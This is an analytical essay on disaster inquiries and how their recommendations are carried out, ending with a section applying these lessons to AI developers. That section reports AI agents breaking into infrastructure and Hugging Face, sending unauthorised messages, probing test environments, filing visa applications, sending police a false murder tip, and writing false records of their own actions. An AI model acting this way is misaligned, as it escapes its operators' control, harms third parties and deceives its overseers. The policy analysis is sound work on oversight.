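Budget pressure is usually the easiest condition for an inquiry to document, but the evidence for a cause is usually strongest when dissent was overruled. In its first recommendation on the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol identified the danger, and the witnesses agreed on who reversed that recommendation. The reversal is also closely linked to the launch, which would have been very unlikely that morning if Thiokol had stood by its advice. Tracing a disaster to a budget cut takes more steps, because an inquiry must show that the cut led to missing staff or equipment and that their absence led to the failure.

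Dissent cannot explain every case, since no one is known to have objected when the operators on Piper Alpha turned to pump A. The people in the control room probably did not know that its valve was missing. Where people did object, commissions have seldom counted how often managers overruled similar objections and no harm followed, although they could often try to do so from the emails and minutes they collect.

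## What happens to the recommendations

Even an inquiry that proves its case thoroughly prevents nothing unless a government or company accepts its recommendations and carries them out, and the changes reduce the danger. Acceptance is the easiest step and gets the most publicity. British ministers accepted all 106 recommendations in Lord Cullen's Piper Alpha report on the day they published it, and BP promised just as quickly to implement the Baker panel's ten.

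Implementing recommendations is slower than accepting them and harder to see from outside. Four years after BP agreed to correct hazards at Texas City, OSHA found much of the work unfinished. Even a reform that is fully in place may have no effect. The Nimrod had a safety case and still caught fire. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of improved safety.

### Which kinds of reform lasted

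The reforms in the earlier cases fall into five types, with different records.

| Type of reform | Adopted | Weakened, delayed or undone |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fix | The Shuttle's redesigned booster joint; guidance on siting refinery trailers; a second sensor for MCAS | The offshore well control rule, which took six years and which the government has since loosened and partly restored |
| Independent safety authority | NASA's headquarters safety office; Britain's Military Aviation Authority | The offshore industry's safety institute, which the industry placed inside its own trade association |
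| Protected dissent | Tracking of seamen's complaints between OSHA and the Coast Guard; penalties for managers who interfere with the FAA's representatives | Boeing's managers could still punish those representatives through pay rankings in 2024 |
| Changes to the regulator | HSE's takeover of offshore safety; the break-up of the Minerals Management Service | The president can still dismiss the director of the American offshore safety bureau at will |
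| More money or time | A lower Shuttle flight rate; the FAA's cap on 737 MAX production | The FAA has since raised the cap |

Recommendations for technical fixes fared best, because one organisation can usually make the change, an outsider can check it, and nobody has to give up authority. Organisations also readily opened new safety offices, but they were slower to give up control of the offices' funding and their staff's careers. After the Challenger accident, for example, safety offices at NASA's centres still got much of their money from the programmes they checked.

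Governments seem fairly willing to reorganise a regulator after a disaster, but a later government can reorganise it again. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the Interior Department put offshore leasing and safety in separate bureaus. President Trump's budget request for 2027 would merge them into a Marine Minerals Administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's bill kept the bureaus' funding separate.

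Recommendations for more money or time are the rarest type. The clearest example is the Rogers Commission's advice on the flight rate; the cap on Boeing's production came from the FAA's own order, not from an inquiry. The rarity is surprising because inquiries often blame schedules and budgets. The reason may be that advice to spend more or fly less requires somebody to give something up, while an inquiry can recommend a third O-ring without saying what NASA should cut to pay for it.

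### Sixty-eight British inquiries

Nobody knows what share of British public inquiries' recommendations have been carried out. The Institute for Government, a think tank, counted 68 public inquiries between 1990 and 2017, which had cost more than £639 million and made over 2,600 recommendations. Marcus Shepheard of the institute reports in *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* that parliamentary select committees had given dedicated scrutiny to the aftermath of only six. He found no good account of whether most of the recommendations had been implemented. In 2018 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that no department was responsible for tracking implementation across government.

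The known failures to implement recommendations tend to come to light when something else goes wrong. The inquiry into the 1987 King's Cross fire recommended better radio communication between transport and emergency workers. The inquest into the London bombings of July 2005 noted that these improvements had never been made. An inquiry into murders by the family doctor Harold Shipman recommended changes to how doctors certify deaths, and the inquiry into poor care at Mid Staffordshire hospitals had to recommend them again.

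Witnesses gave a House of Lords committee more examples in 2024. They said that the deaths at Mid Staffordshire might have been less likely if the National Health Service (NHS) had carried out the recommendations of a 2001 inquiry into Bristol Royal Infirmary, and that the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 might never have happened if the government had made the changes recommended after an inquest into the earlier fire at Lakanal House. UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024) summarises this evidence and calls any failure to implement recommendations "inexcusable", particularly when the government has accepted them.

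The examples are serious, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because ignored recommendations attract attention when another disaster follows and are otherwise forgotten. The claims about Mid Staffordshire and Grenfell are also counterfactual and need the same proof as an inquiry's own findings.

The Thirlwall Inquiry (2024), which is investigating the murders of babies at a hospital in Chester, was asked whether the NHS had acted on earlier recommendations about its culture and governance. Its lawyers listed the recommendations of relevant inquiries and reviews from the past thirty years in a table, grouped them by themes such as patient safety and complaint handling, and searched public sources for evidence that they had been implemented. They showed the table to the health department and included its comments.

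The table is useful for finding advice that inquiries have repeated, but not for calculating a failure rate. The lawyers marked a recommendation green if they found evidence that the NHS had implemented it. They left the space blank if the government had rejected it, if the work was unfinished, or if there was too little evidence to tell. A blank may therefore mean only that nobody published anything. A green mark doesn't necessarily mean that practice changed, since a hospital can adopt a complaints policy without listening to complaints.

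### No duty to reply and nobody left to ask

British law makes it easy to let a recommendation lapse. The *Inquiries Act 2005* does not require the government or anyone else to respond to an inquiry's recommendations or explain a refusal. Once the chair has told the minister that the work is complete, the inquiry loses its powers and staff. In a briefing for another inquiry, the law academic Emma Ireton describes how ministers and senior officials then often change jobs, priorities shift, and departments delay or dilute changes they had accepted in principle (*Framing, Implementing, and Monitoring Public Inquiry Recommendations*, 2025).

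Some inquiry chairs have offered to monitor whether their recommendations are carried out, but have received little encouragement. Alexis Jay, who led the inquiry into child sexual abuse, proposed a small independent group to report on progress, and the government did not respond. It later set up a panel of victims and survivors, but to advise ministers rather than to report on progress. Bereaved families often have to check progress themselves, which the Lords committee called an unfair burden.

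Cost and lobbying also delay reforms, though neither is decisive. The safety case rules were expensive for North Sea operators, but the government insisted on them. In the United States, the bill to remove the limit on oil companies' liability for spills failed in the Senate, and Boeing got its exemption from the deadline for modern cockpit alerts. Reforms can also fail because there are too many recommendations. Ireton cites a 2024 report by England's health safety investigators, who found that hospitals receive so many uncoordinated and sometimes contradictory recommendations that managers struggle to decide which to act on.

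There is a good argument for leaving recommendations non-binding. Elected governments, unlike inquiries, have to raise taxes and choose between a safer railway and a new hospital. Inquiries can also be wrong about causes, especially when they blame a budget or a culture, so a government that carried out every recommendation would sometimes waste money. But this argument only supports a right to refuse, and a minister can refuse in public and give reasons.

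That was roughly the compromise the Lords committee wanted. It asked for a published response within three months of each report, with an implementation plan and reasons for any refusal, followed by annual progress reports. It also wanted a new parliamentary committee to monitor the results. Unlike a Lords committee that studied the Act in 2014, it did not ask for a legal duty on public bodies to respond.

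The government agreed to respond as swiftly as possible but thought six months was more realistic. It promised guidance and left Parliament to decide on the proposed committee. Ireton records that neither the guidance nor the committee existed by September 2025. In July 2026, the Nuffield Foundation was still publicising calls to overhaul the system.

The main change so far is a public online record of recommendations and government responses, which the Grenfell Tower Inquiry had asked for. It went live in July 2025 and will eventually cover every public inquiry since 2004. However, departments report on their own progress, and the record leaves out responses from companies, hospitals and other bodies.

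### How a standing agency closes a recommendation

The NTSB and the CSB are permanent bodies, so they can follow up on their recommendations after publishing a report. American law also requires certain officials and agencies to respond to those recommendations, even if only to reject them, a requirement that British inquiries lack. The transportation secretary must answer an NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the labour secretary, whose department includes OSHA, have 180 days to answer the CSB.

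Each agency keeps a public list showing whether a recommendation is open or closed and whether the agency considers the response acceptable. Staff compare the recipient's letters and documents with what the agency asked for. "Closed, acceptable" means the agency is satisfied with the completed action, which may differ from the one it first proposed. For example, the CSB could close its recommendation about refinery trailers once the American Petroleum Institute had written suitable guidance, even if some refineries had not moved their trailers.

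The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. Such a figure depends heavily on what the agency counts. Suppose an agency has made 100 recommendations and closed 60 as acceptable and 15 as unacceptable, leaving 25 open. Its success rate is 80% if it counts only closed recommendations, but 60% if it counts all of them.

Comparing the NTSB's rate with that of a one-off inquiry would also be unfair. The NTSB can wait decades for an answer and can accept an alternative, which a dissolved commission cannot do. Many of its recommendations ask a particular recipient for specific equipment or a rule change, which is easier to complete than advice to improve a culture. The NTSB also decides for itself whether an action is good enough, while the British record relies on the departments that had to act.

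### Fifty recommendations after the Washington collision

Even a permanent agency depends on others to carry out its recommendations, as the NTSB's most prominent recent case shows. On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. A year later the NTSB blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport with nothing to keep them apart from airliners. It also found that the collision resulted partly from the FAA's failure to review its own data and to act on earlier recommendations to move the helicopters. The NTSB issued 50 new recommendations in response.

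The most contested recommendations concern the aircraft-tracking system ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, and one with ADS-B In can show its pilots the aircraft around them. Most aircraft near busy airports had to have ADS-B Out but not ADS-B In. The Army helicopter was flying with its broadcast switched off under an exception for sensitive missions, although it was on a training flight. Investigators found that the equipment would not have worked even if it had been switched on.

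*NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reports that NTSB simulations suggested ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB also said that the technology would have prevented the accident. That is very likely, because 59 seconds is plenty of time to change course. Still, it assumes that busy pilots would have noticed the alert and reacted correctly, and the NTSB had criticised Boeing for making that kind of assumption.

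Nearly everyone in Congress said they wanted reform, and it stalled anyway.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which required ADS-B In |
| Early 2026 | The House voted on the ROTOR Act under a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, and it fell one vote short |
| April 2026 | The House passed its own, broader ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10 |
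| July 2026 | The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, urged Congress to end the standoff, but lawmakers left for their August recess without a deal |
| November 2026 | Negotiators agreed on the rules for civilian aircraft, but not yet on those for the military |
| 7 December 2026 | Leaders of the House and Senate committees announced a compromise |

The House bill tried to cover all 50 recommendations, but the NTSB objected that its original version did not fully adopt several of them, including the ADS-B In requirement. Supporters of each bill could therefore say that theirs was better for safety. This makes rival legislation an effective form of resistance, even if nobody intends it as one, because a member of Congress can vote for reform and still help to block it.

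In July the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that his agency could move forward on ADS-B without a new law but would prefer direction from lawmakers (Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). He had a reason to wait, since a rule backed by Congress would be harder to challenge or reverse, but the NTSB had just blamed the FAA for failing to act on warnings.

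According to Blair's *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash* (2026), the compromise requires aircraft to have ADS-B In by 2031, six years after the collision. The military could no longer switch off its broadcasts on routine or training flights. The FAA would have a year to change its rules, auditors would compare the military's use of the exception before and after the reform, and an expert panel would assess how the FAA manages safety. These terms come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), a statement by the committee's Democrats, whose leader co-sponsored the bill.

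The equipment rules will be easy to check, but the NTSB found a deeper problem in the FAA's failure to notice danger in its own data, and it will be harder to tell whether that has improved. As of 7 December, Congress had not voted, and committee leaders expected to attach the bill to a larger package, possibly one to fund the government. The victims' families had done much to keep the bill under consideration by repeatedly visiting the Capitol. Photographs in Associated Press' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another* (2026) show them standing around 67 empty chairs on its west front in November.

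### Six attempts to close the Chemical Safety Board

President Trump has proposed ending the CSB's funding six times since 2017, but Congress has kept funding it. The proposal for 2026 would have "permanently cancelled" the board by 30 September 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board faces elimination in White House FY 2026 budget proposal*. Congress gave it $14 million instead. For 2027 the president again requested no funding, and the board had to publish the request itself. CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* gives the reason as a plan to "streamline functions across government".

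The administration also argues that an independent agency of this kind is unconstitutional because the president cannot supervise it, and that the CSB duplicates work that belongs to the EPA and OSHA. The CSB's staff reply that no other federal agency has finding the causes of chemical disasters as its main task. The Texas City case supports them, because the CSB criticised OSHA for choosing its inspections by injury rates, a fault OSHA would have had to find in itself if it had been the only investigator.

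On 26 May 2026, while Congress was considering the budget, a tank holding 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The CSB sent a team. *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026) points out that the board could have run out of money before finishing, because its investigations usually take six to 18 months. The first House draft had cut the board's budget to $8 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. On 5 June, ten days after the rupture, the committee approved a bill with the full $14 million. The timing suggests that the disaster helped restore the money, though Congress had also rescued the board in years without such a disaster.

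In the summer the House and the Senate each passed a stopgap bill that would keep the CSB at its 2026 funding level into December. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own full-year bill only on 12 November, and in early December Congress was still preparing to vote on funding the government. The board had survived, but only two of its five seats were filled, both by President Biden's nominees. If nobody replaces them when their terms end, the CSB could have a budget but no members. Closing the board would leave nobody to pursue its open recommendations, much as happens when a British inquiry ends.

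### What seems to help

Inquiries and governments have tried several ways of following up. Ireton describes most of them, and each has a weakness.

| Method | Where people tried it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines for published plans | The child sexual abuse inquiry gave institutions six months and could compel a reply | The power ended with the inquiry |
| Hearings on progress | The Manchester Arena bombing inquiry questioned officials in public | The Grenfell chair declined to do the same, because the Act gave him no express power |
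| Recalling the inquiry | The chair of the inquiry into the Soham murders asked for reports after six months | It depended on the government's consent |
| An existing audit office | Northern Ireland's auditors are following up an inquiry into a heating subsidy | Auditors may lack expertise outside finance |
| An independent monitor | The Australian state of Victoria appointed one after its 2009 bushfires | The monitor costs money and covers one inquiry only |

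The Australian monitor has the best reputation. He had a staff of four and a term of about four years. Each department named a senior official to deal with him. He visited sites to see the changes for himself. He raised delays privately before reporting them to the state parliament, which gave officials a reason to fix problems before they became public.

Ireton writes that this method has in some cases led governments to implement every recommendation they accepted. The evidence is thin, consisting of testimony to the Lords committee, some of it from the bushfires monitor, Neil Comrie, who was describing the success of his own work. The claim also leaves out recommendations that the government rejected. A government that agrees to appoint a monitor is probably more committed to reform than others to begin with. BP fell behind on its promises to OSHA while it had a monitor.

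The Manchester Arena inquiry monitored only some of its recommendations, but comparing these with the rest gives weak evidence of whether monitoring works. The chair chose those on which organisations could make substantial progress before the inquiry ended, so they would probably have done better anyway. Nobody appears to have run a more convincing test, either by choosing at random which recommendations to monitor or by comparing similar ones from inquiries with and without a monitor.

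Practitioners also advise inquiries to make few recommendations, name who must carry out each one, and test drafts on the people who would do the work. Naming a recipient is sensible even without evidence that it helps, because nobody can follow up a recommendation addressed only to "the Government". The advice to keep the list short is less certain. The Mid Staffordshire inquiry made 290 recommendations and got more follow-up than almost any other, including a detailed government plan within nine months, while Cullen's 106 changed an entire industry. Both inquiries followed scandals that ministers could not ignore, which may matter more than the number of recommendations.

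An inquiry that consults the people who must implement a reform can learn that it is impractical before recommending it, but consultation also gives those people a chance to weaken the reform. The inquiry can reduce that risk by publishing its first draft alongside the final version, so that readers can see what changed and ask who wanted the change.

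## How far the findings carry over to AI developers

Commissions addressed nearly all of those recommendations to space agencies, armed forces, oil companies, aircraft makers and their regulators. Two papers argue that the findings also apply to companies developing advanced AI. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, hold that the way these companies work predisposes them to the gradual drift that Diane Vaughan described at NASA. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, hold that safety belongs to a whole organisation and its surroundings, so a company cannot establish it by testing a model. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.)

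### Four mechanisms, with uneven evidence

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes, and look for each in AI companies.

| Mechanism | Evidence offered about AI companies | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Competition between a few companies, and between the United States and China | A decision that the pressure changed |
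| False assurance from past success | Reliance on test scores and on earlier releases that caused no disaster | A check that managers skipped for that reason |
| Structural secrecy | Public resignations by safety researchers who said products came first | A warning traced to the point where it stopped |
| Weakened oversight | Companies that write, apply and enforce their own safety policies | Signs that outside oversight was once stronger |

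The evidence on oversight is the best of the four, because anyone can read the policies and see who enforces them. Barkett and colleagues compare this oversight with delegated certification at Boeing. But the FAA took back the powers it had delegated to Boeing, whereas no American regulator has ever had the job of approving AI models.

Their claim about the burden of proof is much weaker. They write that people arguing for caution in AI companies must now prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers had to. Three of the four works they cite for this predate ChatGPT: a book from 2014, a mathematical model of an AI race from 2016 and a paper on the rhetoric of such a race from 2018. This part of the argument is therefore an analogy. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence for structural secrecy than the resignations are, since some OpenAI employees knew of the agents' message board while leaders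 handling the compromise apparently did not.

Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof". A company that was learning from experience would also revise its policies and lose some staff. They suggest comparing successive versions of a company's published policies. Changes that follow new safety findings would point to learning, while looser rules that follow a competitor's release would point to drift. Researchers could make this comparison now, but a safety finding and a competitor's release may come in the same month, and a company can cite one while reacting to the other.

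A review of 33 studies found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation and rail. If the process is common even in industries with good safety records, its presence in an AI company is weak evidence that a disaster is coming.

### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Kroll and colleagues, who work in the same tradition as Nancy Leveson, list six habits that preceded past disasters: misjudging risk, rewarding the wrong things, constantly rushing, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe system, and passing responsibility down to operators.

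Some of the paper's AI examples are well documented. One health-care program used patients' past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had received less care for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her, and prosecutors charged the car's safety driver. These cases show that organisations using AI can misjudge risks and push blame onto front-line workers, as older industries did, but they do not involve the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. On permanent rushing, the paper describes the industry's general preference for speed but does not name an AI product harmed by haste.

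OpenAI's experiment after the breach supports the central claim more directly. The company could make the same model much less likely to break into infrastructure by changing the instructions and software around it. But some of the tendency remained, so an investigator would still have to examine the model. Kroll and colleagues are therefore too quick to reject talk of risk "from AI" as a distraction from the organisations that build it.

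### Where the comparison strains

Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance applies only where there is a standard to deviate from. The Shuttle's designers had expected no damage to the O-rings, so each charred ring was a measurable departure. AI developers have no agreed figure for how often an agent may try to leave its test environment, and Barkett and colleagues observe that common practice then becomes the standard. An investigator could instead hold a company to its own published rules, provided the company cannot quietly rewrite them first. The Marine Board similarly held Stockton Rush to what he had said about noise from the Titan's hull.

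AI developers cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do, and a model may write a false record of its own actions. Both problems will make proximate causes harder to find. They matter less for organisational causes, since the Starliner team identified three while engineers were still looking for the technical fault.

How quickly companies replace their models may be a bigger problem. The House committee could spend 18 months on the 737 MAX because the aircraft would be flying for decades. An AI model may be out of use before an inquiry reports, and repairing it would then help nobody. Technical fixes lasted best in the older cases, but AI inquiries may have to rely more on organisational reforms, which companies and governments have carried out less well. Fixes to test environments, alarms and record-keeping should last longer than fixes to a particular model.

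Most of the people who understand the newest AI models work for the companies that make them, because people learn how the models work by building them. The FAA and the Coast Guard faced a milder shortage of expertise outside the companies they regulated, and it contributed to their failures. The shortage in AI is therefore a reason to expect weak oversight, and it doesn't make the older findings irrelevant.

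The Titan shared several of these features. Its unusual hull was not covered by any accepted standard, the damage was hidden inside the hull wall, and the vessel operated outside regulation. Investigators still showed how OceanGate's management had contributed to its loss. But they could consult many submersible specialists who had never worked for OceanGate, whereas fewer independent experts have full access to the newest AI models.

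Kroll and colleagues offer another reply, drawn from the software industry. Large technology companies use a discipline called site reliability engineering to keep complicated, constantly changing services running. Engineers and managers agree in advance on an "error budget", which limits how much a service may fail. If it may be unavailable 0.1% of the time, for example, it has about 43 minutes a month, and once failures have used these up, the team delays new features. Software companies can therefore bind themselves to a limit that slows releases. But an outage costs the company money at once, while a breach of somebody else's systems may not, and executives can usually override the limit.

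The hardest difference to address is that a serious enough AI failure might leave no chance to learn from it. Barkett and colleagues warn that the damage could be irreversible, or too obscure for anyone to learn from. Every inquiry into the older disasters could draw on surviving institutions, witnesses and records. If the worst harms would allow no inquiry, investigators will have to learn about them from near misses, and a law that requires reports only after someone dies will leave most of the useful evidence unreported.

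### What developers must report now

California comes close to having such a law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and the largest of them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for a mandatory report.

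The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. But according to GovAI, EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers share what they learned with others.

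American federal policy is newer and mostly voluntary. In an agreement of September 2026, President Trump and six companies endorsed internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. The White House's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that notifying the government of incidents was "not optional". It did not say how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force gave itself 120 days from 15 October to settle the government's approach, and discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with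 a 120-day clock*).

Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The unauthorised messages and internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026, more than six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, would probably have qualified as a control incident or a near miss. The federal definition is therefore much more useful than California's, but companies are not required to follow it.

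### Proposed reforms and their precedents

GovAI makes seven recommendations for reporting rules. The older cases offer a precedent, or a warning, for each.

| GovAI's recommendation | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Transocean did not tell the Deepwater Horizon's crew about its near-blowout in the North Sea |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Boeing did not give the FAA its records of a simulator test in which a pilot reacted too slowly |
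| Require independent investigation of serious events | NASA's rules require one after a Type A mishap, but NASA took 21 months to declare one for Starliner |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | No country had registered the Titan, and the Marine Board called for registration |
| Specify which data developers must keep | OceanGate could not find any of the 12 incident reports its log mentioned |
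| Try out legal protection for candid, early reports | Litigants cannot use NTSB reports as evidence in suits for damages |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | The NTSB and the CSB publish whether each recommendation is still open |

Faster reporting will not help if companies are slow to notice incidents. Hoefer recounts that in July an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder, and that Anthropic detected it only in late September. A 15-day reporting deadline that starts on discovery would have made little difference.

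Several bills in Congress cover parts of GovAI's list. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, much as the FAA can ground an airliner. The bill would also require companies to preserve records for investigators.

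Reports are of limited use unless someone investigates them. Barkett and colleagues want a body like the NTSB, independent of both the industry and its regulator, which would publish its findings in full. They also want a confidential channel like the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others can describe mistakes without being blamed. In November 2026, DiMolfetta reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of both parties had proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents.

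That proposal has a discouraging precedent in the Cyber Safety Review Board, which followed President Biden's order for review boards on the NTSB's model (PubKGroup, *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*). The board could not compel evidence, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of telephone companies. A new board would need subpoena power, which the Senate refused the Deepwater Horizon commission, and members whom the government could not easily remove. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would put an AI risk board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of the agencies that wrote the voluntary practices, so its members might have to criticise their own agency's advice.

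Others propose regular outside audits that would not have to wait for an accident. Under a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), licensed verifiers would audit the leading developers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the website LessWrong, reports that the draft's sponsors introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act in July. Classification societies do similar work for ships, but the law let Rush avoid them. A compulsory audit would close that gap, but QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case shows that an outside adviser may approve a document without reading it. Barkett and colleagues propose paying evaluators with money from sources other than the companies they evaluate.

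Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force's chair may let AI companies set up their own body for safety standards. After Deepwater Horizon, the oil industry placed a similar body inside its own trade association, against the commission's advice.

Safety cases could put the burden of proof on AI developers, as they did on North Sea operators. Barkett and colleagues propose releasing a model in stages, requiring positive evidence of safety before each stage, and letting people who are not responsible for shipping the product halt the release. Kroll and colleagues would assign critics to challenge the developer's argument, partly because safety cases can become a paperwork exercise. They warn that merely appointing a devil's advocate does little, since experiments have found that dissent has limited effect when colleagues know it is only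 a role.

Real dissenters need protection. California's law bars retaliation only against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out many others who might notice a danger. Barkett and colleagues would also require managers to answer safety objections in writing and pass the objections up a separate reporting chain. That would have made it harder for Stanley Reinartz to keep the O-ring argument at his own level. It would not have helped David Lochridge, who put his objections in writing to the head of the company and lost his job.

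### Cost, secrecy and national security

At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December 2026, Republicans and industry groups argued that existing laws were underused. Representative Eric Burlison asked how effective a rule could be if Congress took two or three years to write it and the technology had changed by then (Johnson 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). This objection is strong against detailed technical rules but weaker against duties to keep records, report incidents and admit investigators, because those duties do not depend on how a model works.

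Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, told the hearing that the breaches "trace back to human decisions" and that the law could require reasonable care from whoever made them. He is right that people's decisions led to the breaches, and much of the evidence from older industries supports him. But lawsuits are a slow way to warn other companies. The main federal hacking law also requires intent, Johnson notes, and in many of these cases nobody asked the agent to break in.

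Compliance would cost AI developers money, as safety cases did in the North Sea, and the amount depends heavily on the threshold for a report. An agent under test may probe its limits many times a day, and if every attempt counted as a near miss, there would be too many reports for investigators to read. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other industries, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so regulators will have to adjust the threshold as they learn.

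Companies also fear that candour will be used against them. Hoefer notes that a report of what engineers knew, and when, would help a prosecutor as much as another developer. According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would bar courts from using materials that a company created only to prepare its report. The bill would also allow subpoenas and fines of up to $2 million per violation per day. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the protection would apparently not cover emails and logs that existed before the report, which were the best evidence in the older inquiries. A broader promise of immunity would be harder to justify. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report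 critical incidents.

National security is a better reason than embarrassment for keeping an incident secret. A full account of how AI agents broke into a network could show others how to do the same, and it could reveal a model's abilities to a foreign rival. Private channels can carry some of this information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading AI companies to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but reports that the details of how they use it are unclear. A House subcommittee has proposed that the Defense Department track AI incidents, with protection for people who disclose them (Wiley, *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, 2026).

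The Nimrod Review published budgets, names and the history of hazard H73 despite military secrecy, while British forces were still fighting in Afghanistan. An investigator could likewise withhold the method of an attack and still publish who received the alerts and who let the test continue. Someone outside the company and the security agencies would have to check what was withheld, because exceptions tend to be applied more and more widely. Before the Washington collision, for example, the Army had extended its exception for sensitive missions to a training flight.
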